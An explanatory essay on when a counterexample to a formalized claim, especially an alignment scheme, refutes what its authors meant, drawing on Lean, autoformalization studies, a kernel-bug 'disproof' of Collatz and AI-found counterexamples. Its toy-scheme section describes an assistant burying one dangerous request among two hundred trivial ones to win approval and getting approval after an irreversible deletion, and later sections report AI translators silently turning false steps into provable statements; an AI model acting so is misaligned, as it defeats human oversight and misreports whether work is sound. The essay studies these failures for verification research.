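# When a Counterexample to a Formalized Alignment Scheme Refutes the Scheme Its Authors Intended

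## Alignment schemes, their formal versions, and counterexamples

An alignment scheme is a proposal for building, training or overseeing an AI system so that it behaves as its designers want. In one well-known scheme, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Another gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Schemes usually start as prose, which is hard to test because when a critic describes a case where the scheme fails, the authors can often reply that they never meant to cover it. Researchers therefore restate schemes in exact terms, as definitions, mathematical models, or theorems with their assumptions listed.

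The intended claim is what a scheme's authors mean to assert about it, including assumptions they never wrote down. A formalization restates that claim in mathematical or machine-readable terms, producing a formal statement, the exact sentence that someone can prove or refute. A counterexample to a general statement is a case that meets the statement's conditions but breaks its conclusion. The witness is the particular object or situation that the counterexample exhibits. For example, 2 is the witness in the counterexample to "every prime number is odd".

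A counterexample can disprove the formal statement without disproving the intended claim, because the two differ on the case it uses. Such a counterexample is statement-only. A refuting counterexample shows that the intended claim is false.

### A toy scheme

An invented scheme, small enough to keep in mind, makes the vocabulary concrete: an assistant takes no irreversible action without informed human approval. Number the steps of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write a(t) for the action the assistant takes at step t. The formal version reads:

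> for every step t, if action a(t) is irreversible, then a(t) is approved

The claim is that this sentence holds in every run of an assistant built to the design. A counterexample is therefore a run with a step t at which a(t) is irreversible and not approved. For example, the assistant might delete the only copy of a photograph at step 12 without anyone's approval.

The formal sentence leaves "irreversible" and "approved" undefined. The prose version required *informed human* approval, but the formal version says only "approved". A definition could restore the missing conditions by counting an action as approved only if a person who understood its consequences agreed to it beforehand. The formal sentence would read the same whether or not the definition included those conditions.

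### Why people ask AI systems for counterexamples

Proving that the toy scheme works would require covering every possible run, including runs with users, software and instructions that nobody has thought of, but a critic can refute it with one run. Whoever checks the critic's work must answer two questions about one step. One failing case is usually much easier to check than a complete design. This makes counterexamples attractive to request from an AI system whose reasoning people cannot follow or do not trust, since they can check a counterexample regardless of who found it.

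The Jacobian conjecture illustrates this. It concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squashes space around each point, and near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller generalised it in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians later claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

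On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. It fits in one social media post. In the form that Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it, with the variables renamed, the map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

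- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample takes two calculations. The determinant must be a non-zero constant, and it equals −2 everywhere. The map must also have no inverse, which follows if it sends different points to the same place. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which can be confirmed by hand. At the first point x and y are zero, so the first coordinate of the image is z, or −1/4, and the others are zero. At the second point xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant is more tedious to compute by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* supplies a short piece of Mathematica code that verifies the example.

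A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this map. Tao points out that the determinant of such a degree-seven map could have degree as high as 18, so 1,329 non-constant coefficients all have to cancel, while a generic degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result on the day it was announced, using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step. They also proved that the entries of their formal determinant are the partial derivatives of the map, which guards against checking the wrong object. They obtained counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

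Some witnesses are longer. In extracts that skybrian reposted in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician who writes the blog Xena describes two other AI-found counterexamples. One answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in 1,076 lines of computer-checkable proof, and the blogger needed under five minutes to be satisfied. The other, to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, relied on a number theory theorem whose proof runs to more than a hundred pages, and a full computer-checkable version came to 1.2 million lines.

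A smaller episode in the same extracts bears more directly on alignment schemes. The blogger had asked two AI models to write an exposition of some classic papers, then gave the document to another AI tool, which reported that one claim in it was false and produced an explicit counterexample. The counterexample was correct, but the document had misdescribed a standard construction, so the blogger called it a "false alarm" and fixed the document. He still preferred this to being told that the tool could not follow the argument, which was reasonable because he had missed the mistake himself. In the terms above, this was a useful statement-only counterexample.

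The Jacobian counterexample clearly refuted what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, because the conjecture was already an exact mathematical statement. Alignment schemes are rarely that exact at first. For example, a scheme may depend on whether a person's approval was informed, which nobody can compute the way they would compute a determinant.

### What Lean checks

Much of the recent evidence on AI-produced mathematics comes from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer checks step by step. Leonardo de Moura created it, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. A user writes a statement and then proves it, often with automated routines called tactics. Each tactic produces a piece of fully explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's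 logic. Because of this check, Lean's developers can say that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness.

None of this addresses whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The post gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like this theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, so the statement is false: if a, b and c are 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0.

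Lean still accepts the code, because a statement has to be well-formed to compile but does not have to be true. Lean would also accept a proof of the statement's negation, which takes only a line or two. Someone could then accurately announce that Lean had checked a disproof of a statement named "FermatsLastTheorem". This would not conflict with Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of the correctly stated theorem, because the two results concern different statements. The repair, meaning a change to the formal statement that excludes the witness and keeps the purpose, is to require that a, b and c be positive. Excluding only the case where all three are 0 would be too narrow, since a = 0 with b = c = 1 also breaks the statement.

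A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal claim it translates. Lean's official manual separates this question from whether the statement has a valid proof. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, from the tick marks that appear beside a finished theorem to a tool called comparator, which builds a suspect proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the statement in a separate, trusted file. Each check guards against more kinds of error or trickery in the proof than the last, but all of them assume that the formal statement is the right one. Even with comparator, the manual lists human error in the trusted file as a remaining issue. A competent reader can tell at a glance whether a two-line statement about Fermat is faithful, but Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem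 in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

### Where a gap can open

A valid counterexample to a formal statement can miss the intended claim in three ways.

A misstatement is a translation error in which the formal statement means something its authors would reject if they read it correctly, as in the Fermat example. In the toy scheme, suppose the definition of "approved" includes any action that a person approves at some step of the run. An assistant could then delete the photograph at step 12 and get approval for the deletion at step 40. The authors would see the mistake as soon as somebody pointed to the definition.

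A loophole remains even under that kind of reading. The authors wrote the statement they meant to write, but an assistant can still satisfy or violate it in a way that misses their purpose. It might hide one dangerous request among two hundred trivial ones, so that a tired user approves them all. Or it might break the rule harmlessly by saying good morning without permission, because a greeting can't be undone.

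An idealization is a simplifying assumption in the model that is false of real systems. The toy scheme assumes that every action is either reversible or irreversible, and that which one it is is fixed and known when the assistant acts. But deleting one of two copies of a file is reversible only until the disk holding the other copy fails. Modellers make such assumptions on purpose, and often openly, so pointing one out does not by itself count against a scheme. The assumption may matter a great deal, however, if the scheme works only because of it.

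These cases are not always easy to tell apart. If the formal definition of "approved" leaves out whether the person understood the request, the omission may be a mistake in formalizing the scheme or a deliberate choice with an unforeseen consequence. Which it is depends only on what the authors intended.

### When the checker is at fault

A separate kind of failure doesn't refute even the formal statement. In July 2026, for example, Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lothar Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A counterexample would be a starting number that never reaches 1, and extensive searches have found none.

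*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), published on August 1, reports that Ramana Kumar released the supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, on July 25. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the proposition that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The bug was in how the kernel processed definitions in which the new type appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for such definitions. If the rules for constructing objects didn't use a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. A malformed term in that position could lead the kernel to accept a proof of False. Every statement follows from False, so the negation of the Collatz conjecture could be proved without finding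 a starting number that violates the conjecture. Triggering the bug required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the malformed term. De Moura classifies the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers, and wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an unsound proof that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that nanoda had a bug unrelated to Lean's, which its maintainers had fixed a week before the Lean report, and that Kumar's file exploited both bugs using an out-of-date version of nanoda. He adds that a security-focused AI from OpenAI later found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all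 of them. This weakens Paulson's point but does not fully refute it, because those bugs were found through a deliberate search and not by nanoda in ordinary use.

Lean's defences have improved since. One command now rechecks a project with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Bugs in the compiler or runtime could still cause trouble. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

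A short witness offers some protection against bugs in a proof checker. Anyone who doubts Isabelle can check the Jacobian map in Lean, in Mathematica or on paper, and it is hard to imagine one bug that would corrupt all of these checks. Better kernels would not help with the misstated Fermat theorem, because even a perfect checker would correctly accept its disproof.

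## How a formal statement comes to say the wrong thing

In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language such as Lean. Lean rejects a translation that breaks its grammar or combines incompatible types of object, but it accepts many wrong translations. A counterexample to one of these may not refute the original claim, depending on whether the error made the statement stronger or weaker.

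### Stronger and weaker statements

Let I be the intended claim and F the formal statement. If F implies I, F may also assert something extra, and a counterexample to F might refute only that extra part without refuting I. If I implies F, a counterexample to F also refutes I, because a claim that implies something false is itself false. A proof of F, by contrast, establishes I if F implies I, but may not if F is weaker than I.

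To confirm that a refutation of the formal statement also refutes the intended claim, a reader only needs to check that the intended claim implies the formal statement. If neither implies the other, the refutation doesn't show whether the intended claim is true or false without further argument.

Most theorems have the form "whenever these hypotheses hold, this conclusion holds". Dropping a hypothesis makes the statement too strong, because the conclusion now has to hold in extra cases. Any of those cases can be a statement-only counterexample, and a refutation that rests on one is a spurious refutation. Weakening the conclusion makes the statement too weak, because a case that violates the intended conclusion may still satisfy the weaker one, and a real refutation then stays hidden.

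Both errors are easy to make in the toy scheme, where every irreversible action needs approval. If a translator drops the word "irreversible", an assistant that opens a file without asking breaks the formal rule. If the translator also lets "approved" cover later approval, as in the earlier example, a search for counterexamples would find the opened file and miss the deleted photograph.

### Kinds of misstatement

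The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three Lean versions of it, all of which compile. With the variables renamed, the faithful one is:

```lean
example (S : Set ℝ) (g : ℝ → ℝ) (compact : IsCompact S)
    (nonempty : S.Nonempty) (cont : ContinuousOn g S) :
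    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ s ∈ S, g s ≤ g m := by sorry
```

The first two lines give the hypotheses. The third gives the conclusion, that some point m of S has g(s) ≤ g(m) for every s in S. The word `sorry` stands in for a proof.

Their second version drops the hypothesis `nonempty`. The empty set is compact but has no point where a function could attain a maximum, so it is a valid counterexample to the formal statement. No mathematician would say it refutes the extreme value theorem. But the English sentence also leaves out nonemptiness, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version.

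*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI pipeline produced a similar spurious refutation in tests. The original claim was that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 when a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1. Herald, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, kept the consequence that abc = 1 but dropped the requirement that a, b and c be roots of the polynomial. A prover then refuted the translation with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

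The third version of the extreme value theorem changes the order of the quantifiers, "there is" and "for every":

```lean
    ∀ s ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, g s ≤ g m
```

Now m can be different for each s, so taking m = s always works. The conclusion is trivially true, even for functions that have no maximum. Mohammad and Sheikh consider this the most likely failure in practice because the statement remains provable. Someone looking for counterexamples will not find any, because none exist.

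A wrong number type can be hard to see on the page. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality from a project on the prime number theorem that contained the term n^(3/2). The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had translated it into Lean using natural-number division, which discards remainders, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n ^ (3 / 2) = n := by simp
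```

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly proved the misstated inequality. Another contributor to the project later pointed out the mistake and fixed the statement. Tao took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, since it had compiled and "looked" right. The effect of such an error depends on where the term appears. At n = 100 the intended value is 1,000 and the formal one is 100, so the error makes an upper bound much stronger and a lower bound much weaker.

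Tao thought the project would have caught the mistake anyway when somebody tried to use the lemma. A mistake in a refuted statement is less likely to be caught this way, because people rarely build on a statement they believe to be false.

A vacuous statement is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together. Cornish and colleagues took a step from a solution in which x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and changed its conclusion from the correct 3ˣ⁺² = 45 to 51. Kimina, another specialised translator, declared the variable to be a natural number:

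```lean
example (k : ℕ) (hk : 3 ^ k = 5) : 3 ^ (k + 2) = 51 := by sorry
```

No natural number satisfies the hypothesis, so the false conclusion follows, as would any other. Again a real error disappears.

A true theorem can become false when its formalization makes one of its conditions trivially true. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example from a topology textbook. An analytic function g on a connected open region of the complex plane has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and sends every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The paper's AI translator wrote the loop condition so that it never used the loop in question and was always satisfied. This reduced the theorem to the claim that every such function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with zero removed.

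Wrong definitions often come from conventions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. For example, it sets the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to the zero matrix. Zhang and colleagues report what this did to a simple exercise, which asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In outline, the translation was:

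```lean
example (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (nonempty : G.Nonempty) (inv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G)
    (mul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

The set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

Another convention made the formal version of a problem false in miniF2F, a standard test set of 488 competition-style problems. The problem gives a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Mathlib's power function uses a definition suited to complex numbers, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1, not −2. As a result, r ≈ −143.55 also satisfies the hypothesis, but it makes r³ + 1/r³ negative. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) contains a formal proof that a negative r is a counterexample.

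Silent correction is the name Cornish and colleagues give to translating a false claim into a true statement. Given the false step 2 × 54 = 118, the translator StepFun produced a theorem with the right answer, in effect:

```lean
example : 2 * 54 = 108 := by norm_num
```

In a less obvious case, Claude Opus 4.7 used the false equation "change = amount paid + total cost" as both a hypothesis and the conclusion, so the theorem was trivially provable. In both cases, someone checking whether the original step was wrong would have received a proof.

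Correcting a claim while formalizing it is sometimes reasonable. Zhang and colleagues found nine statements in their textbooks that were false as written, including two about products of spaces that fail when one factor is empty and the other isn't compact. Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition that the factors are nonempty, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated the sentences literally. The corrected versions are closer to what the textbook's author meant, but the literal ones are more useful for finding the textbook's mistakes. A counterexample to a literal version would be statement-only even though the translator made no mistake, because the textbook itself omitted the condition.

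### How often translations are wrong

Three studies from 2026 report both how many translations Lean accepted and how many were faithful. Zhang and colleagues had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with search tools and feedback from Lean, translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues drew about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs and other items from 103 graduate textbooks, tested translators on the statements and definitions, and used an AI judge called CriticLean. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin ran Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*.

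| Study | Translator and material | Passed Lean | Passed and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 agent, textbook statements | 87.2% compiled | 57.7% |
| Patel and colleagues | ReForm 8B, graduate-level statements | 19.0% compiled | 9.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, graduate-level definitions | 28.5% compiled | 16.7% |
| igorrivin | Aristotle, analysis problems | 97.6% proved | 67.3% |

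The first row has the best support, because three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the AI judges rejected. They confirmed 54 as errors. Allowing for mistakes among the accepted translations too, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the agent's translations that compiled were wrong.

The low MathAtlas figures are mostly due to translations that didn't compile, which can't mislead anyone about a counterexample. About half of the statements that did compile were faithful. The models tested were also fairly small open ones, not the strongest available. The result on the 700 or so items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions matters more. The best score there was 2.6%, and alignment schemes will probably resemble these items, since no library contains a definition of informed approval.

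I would put less weight on the Pólya–Szegő audit.

The post that reports it also advertises igorrivin's own competing pipeline, at 97.4%, and does not explain how the statements were graded. In some of its examples, Aristotle proved supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem, which is more an omission than a misstatement. In one example, though, Aristotle clearly weakened the conclusion. The problem says that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out that there is only one.

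Feedback from Lean contributes to the problem. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling translations of the 227 statements, and the judges accepted 45. When Zhang and colleagues gave it Lean's error messages and let it try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. But the number of translations that compiled and that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. An agent that revises until the errors stop can remove the part of the statement that caused them.

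Training translators to produce provable statements may have a similar effect. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions and had an AI model make a false version of each. Four specialised translators and four general-purpose models translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute every result. All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of the four at keeping true steps true, also silently corrected false steps most often on the three harder sets of problems. The general-purpose models did this much less. But the researchers had told those models not to correct mistakes and had shown them examples of false statements translated literally, so the prompt may explain some of the difference.

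Newer models translate considerably better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. GPT-5.2, the sole judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own translations without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and then OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 compiling translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and classified only 4 as translation errors, though Claude Opus 5.5 was partly judging its own work. Confirmed errors were therefore 0.5% and 1.4% of the two models' compiling output. The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen these public textbooks in training.

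### How far to trust automated judges

Most of these figures depend on AI judges, whose reliability varies a lot with the setting. On a random sample of 59 of Aristotle's translations, the two judges used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The reviewers confirmed about 96% of the judges' approvals but about 77% of their rejections.

Ospanov and colleagues found a much worse automated judge, which passed 97% of Herald's translations of miniF2F, while Lean experts passed 66%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem and the experts graded only the first attempt that compiled. More attempts give a lenient judge more chances to approve a wrong translation. When each translator had a single attempt, the judge was too strict instead. It passed 59% of Kimina's translations on the test half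 of miniF2F, while the experts passed 88%.

Judges also do worse on harder mathematics. Patel and colleagues tested CriticLean on 200 human-labelled graduate-level items. It judged 75% of statements and 80% of definitions correctly, compared with 83% and 86% on two earlier benchmarks. GPT-5.2 with a specially written prompt reached 80% on statements and 86% on definitions. The MathAtlas scores rely on CriticLean's judgments, so they are rough.

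Mohammad and Sheikh measured which errors an AI judge misses, using more than 2,100 pairs of statements in which they had planted known errors. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the judge caught 63% of the errors overall. It caught 74% of quantifier errors and 67% of hypothesis errors, but only 42% of errors in number type. Checking whether a prover could prove the statement caught 41%, and checking only whether the statement compiled caught 11%.

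A judge's rejections also become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. This would explain why so few of GPT-5.2's rejections of the newer models held up. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave grades of 10 and 2 to identical translations from the two models.

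Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the same study, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of Aristotle's translations, and Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements. One of these was false because it omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b. In miniF2F itself, which people had formalized by hand, Ospanov and colleagues found that the English and the Lean did not match in more than half of the problems, and that 16 statements were unprovable as written.

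### Why refutations select for misstatements

Even a low rate of misstatement can produce mostly spurious refutations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 1,000 formal statements are misstated, and that an AI prover refutes 60% of the misstated ones and 2% of the faithful ones. It then refutes 30 misstated statements and 19 faithful ones. If, for simplicity, every refutation of a misstated statement counts as spurious, 30 of the 49 refutations are spurious.

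- Of the 50 misstated statements, the prover refutes 30.
- Of the 950 faithful statements, it refutes 19.

So 30 of the 49 refutations, or 61%, are spurious, although 95% of the statements are sound. In general, if a fraction m of statements are misstated, and the prover refutes a fraction s of those and a fraction r of the faithful ones, the spurious share is

> ms / (ms + (1 − m)r)

With these values of s and r, most refutations are spurious whenever more than about 3.2% of statements are misstated. If 1% are misstated, 23% of refutations are spurious. The share also depends on how many of the original claims are false. If the prover could refute only 0.2% of the faithful statements, because nearly all the claims were true, 94% of refutations would be spurious. The competition problems in miniF2F are close to the limiting case, in which every original claim is a true theorem and any refutation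 of its formal version must therefore be spurious.

A better prover does not necessarily lower the share of refutations that are spurious. If it refutes 50% more statements in both groups, it produces 45 spurious refutations and 28.5 real ones on average, so 61% are still spurious. Spurious counterexamples may also turn up sooner, since the empty set and the zero matrix are among the first things anyone would try. Tao makes a related point about proofs, that a person formalizing a lemma might notice it was suspiciously easy, while an AI tool might not.

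Filtering the statements through a judge first would lower the spurious share to 38%. The judge Mohammad and Sheikh tested catches 63% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of faithful statements. A judge that good would leave about 11 spurious refutations and 18 real ones, assuming that the errors it misses are no easier to refute than the ones it catches.

One could also check faithfulness only after a statement is refuted, which in this example means reading 49 statements instead of 1,000. That would expose the statements that are too strong but miss those that are too weak, because a statement with a weakened conclusion or impossible hypotheses is usually not refuted.

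## Disputes over whether an AI result settles the intended question

When an AI system settles a question, someone still has to check that it is the question people meant. Many AI answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős failed that check. The disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes and a proof about the equations of fluid flow have held up better, though critics can still question what the Lean verification covers.

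### Erdős problems with a missing condition

Thomas Bloom's website ErdosProblems.com collects problems that Erdős posed. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own verifier kept 212 answers. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

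Of the 63 valid answers, 50 (79%) addressed a question other than the intended one, often a trivial one. This usually happened because Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions and interpreted a technical term, such as "convolution" or "complete", in a legitimate but unintended way. A system that had the definitions would presumably do better. In other cases, the website had miscopied a problem or Erdős had left something out.

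Erdős himself misstated Problem 75. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours, and an independent set is a set of points with no two joined. Erdős asked whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though its finite pieces all have large independent sets. Specifically, for every ε > 0, every piece with n points should contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

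Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece that needs k colours, for k at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A piece with n points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The points of its most common colour form an independent set of size at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3), which for large n is more than n^(1−ε).

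The proof is correct. But Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that the graph was also supposed to have only ℵ₁ points. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted this condition. He had included it in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in another 1995 paper.

The effect of the omission is easiest to see in a stronger version of the problem, where the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the n points. Another Google DeepMind model answered that version with a graph whose points are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from an ordered set D, where (x, y) is joined to (y, z). Given a piece with n points, suppose each element of D is assigned to the left or the right by its own coin toss, and a pair is kept if its x is on the left and its y is on the right. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some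 outcome keeps at least n/4 of them. No two of the kept pairs are joined, because the shared element y would have to be on both sides.

The proof uses a set D with 2^ℵ₁ elements to give this graph chromatic number ℵ₁. The graph then has 2^ℵ₁ points, more than ℵ₁, so it does not meet the condition that Erdős left out. The proof also needs the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom that the human editors had to add.

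The objection that an AI result answers the wrong question needs evidence. The evidence is good for problem 75, because Erdős had published the missing condition decades before any AI system attempted the problem, and the graph in the stronger version demonstrably violates it. Without such evidence, the objector may only be saying that a different question would have been more interesting.

Feng and colleagues mention a similar flaw in problem 124. People noticed that flaw more easily because the solution was a trivial reduction to known results, whereas even the misstated version of problem 75 was not trivial.

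### Three disproofs of Connes's rigidity conjecture

In mathematics a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Each group G has a group von Neumann algebra L(G), an algebra of infinite matrices that comes from the way G rearranges its own elements. Very different groups can have the same algebra, but Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that if G is a countable ICC group with property (T), and L(G) and L(H) are isomorphic, meaning the same up to relabelling, then G and H are isomorphic too.

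A group is ICC if every element h except the identity has infinitely many conjugates ghg⁻¹ as g varies over the group. Property (T) is a rigidity condition. It requires that whenever the group acts by rotations on a space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one, and almost fixes some vector, it exactly fixes some non-zero vector.

OpenAI published a disproof on August 1, 2026, as one of ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean.

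One could object that the objects in the Lean code do not match those in Connes's conjecture. An error in the formal definition of an ICC group, property (T) or a group von Neumann algebra could make the counterexample irrelevant to the conjecture. Using the same model for the argument, the manuscript and the code makes this worry more reasonable, since one misunderstanding could affect all three.

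The refutation of the conjecture no longer depends on those definitions, however, because other disproofs do not use OpenAI's code. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives one, which Zhou found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, five days before OpenAI's announcement. He used Lean only for selected parts and takes responsibility for the whole proof.

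Both constructions combine a commutative group D with another group H that acts on it. The von Neumann algebra of the combined group depends on how H moves the points of a certain probability space built from D, but not on the rule for adding elements in D, so two different combined groups can have the same algebra. OpenAI's construction keeps H fixed and changes D. In one version, adding any element of D to itself gives zero, while in the other, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. Since no element of H except the identity has finite order, only one of the combined groups contains an element of order four, and the two can't be isomorphic. Zhou keeps D and H and changes how H acts on D.

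Anthropic published another counterexample in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. One group consists of pairs (n, g), where n is a list of four integers and g is a 4 × 4 integer matrix that preserves a standard form. The other group has the same matrices but shifts the entries of n by halves in a pattern that depends on g.

In the unshifted group, the pairs with n = 0 form a subgroup that is a copy of the group of matrices. The shifted group has no corresponding subgroup. Any isomorphism between the two groups would have to match the integer lists in one with those in the other, and would therefore carry the copy into the shifted group, so the groups are not isomorphic. Their algebras are still isomorphic, because measurable functions that are not elements of either group can undo the half-shifts. The written proof establishes all the required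 properties using the ordinary definitions, and the unshifted group is a textbook example of property (T).

Anthropic's manuscript refutes the conjecture in the form where both groups, G and H, are ICC with property (T), while Zhou states it with H as any countable group. A counterexample to the narrower form also refutes the broader one. The two forms are equivalent, since a result of Connes and Vaughan Jones implies that any countable group with the same algebra as G must also be ICC with property (T).

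Specialists and reference works now treat the conjecture as false. Weisstein describes it in the past tense in his MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*. He adds that OpenAI's construction gives infinitely many such groups with the same algebra, which also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether the number is always finite.

A defender of Connes might still say he had lattices in mind. These are discrete groups inside continuous ones; the 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1 are an example. Lattices were the main known examples of infinite groups with property (T) when he made the conjecture. Zhou reports that specialists later came to consider the original conjecture too broad. Cyril Houdayer formulated a narrower version, in which two lattices in suitable continuous groups can have the same algebra only if the continuous groups are the same.

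None of the three constructions refutes Houdayer's version, because all their groups contain an infinite commutative normal subgroup and the lattices he considers do not. But Connes did not restrict his conjecture to lattices, so the constructions still refute it. Houdayer's version is better understood as a repair of that conjecture, although, unusually, he proposed it before anyone had a counterexample.

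### A different proof of the same theorem

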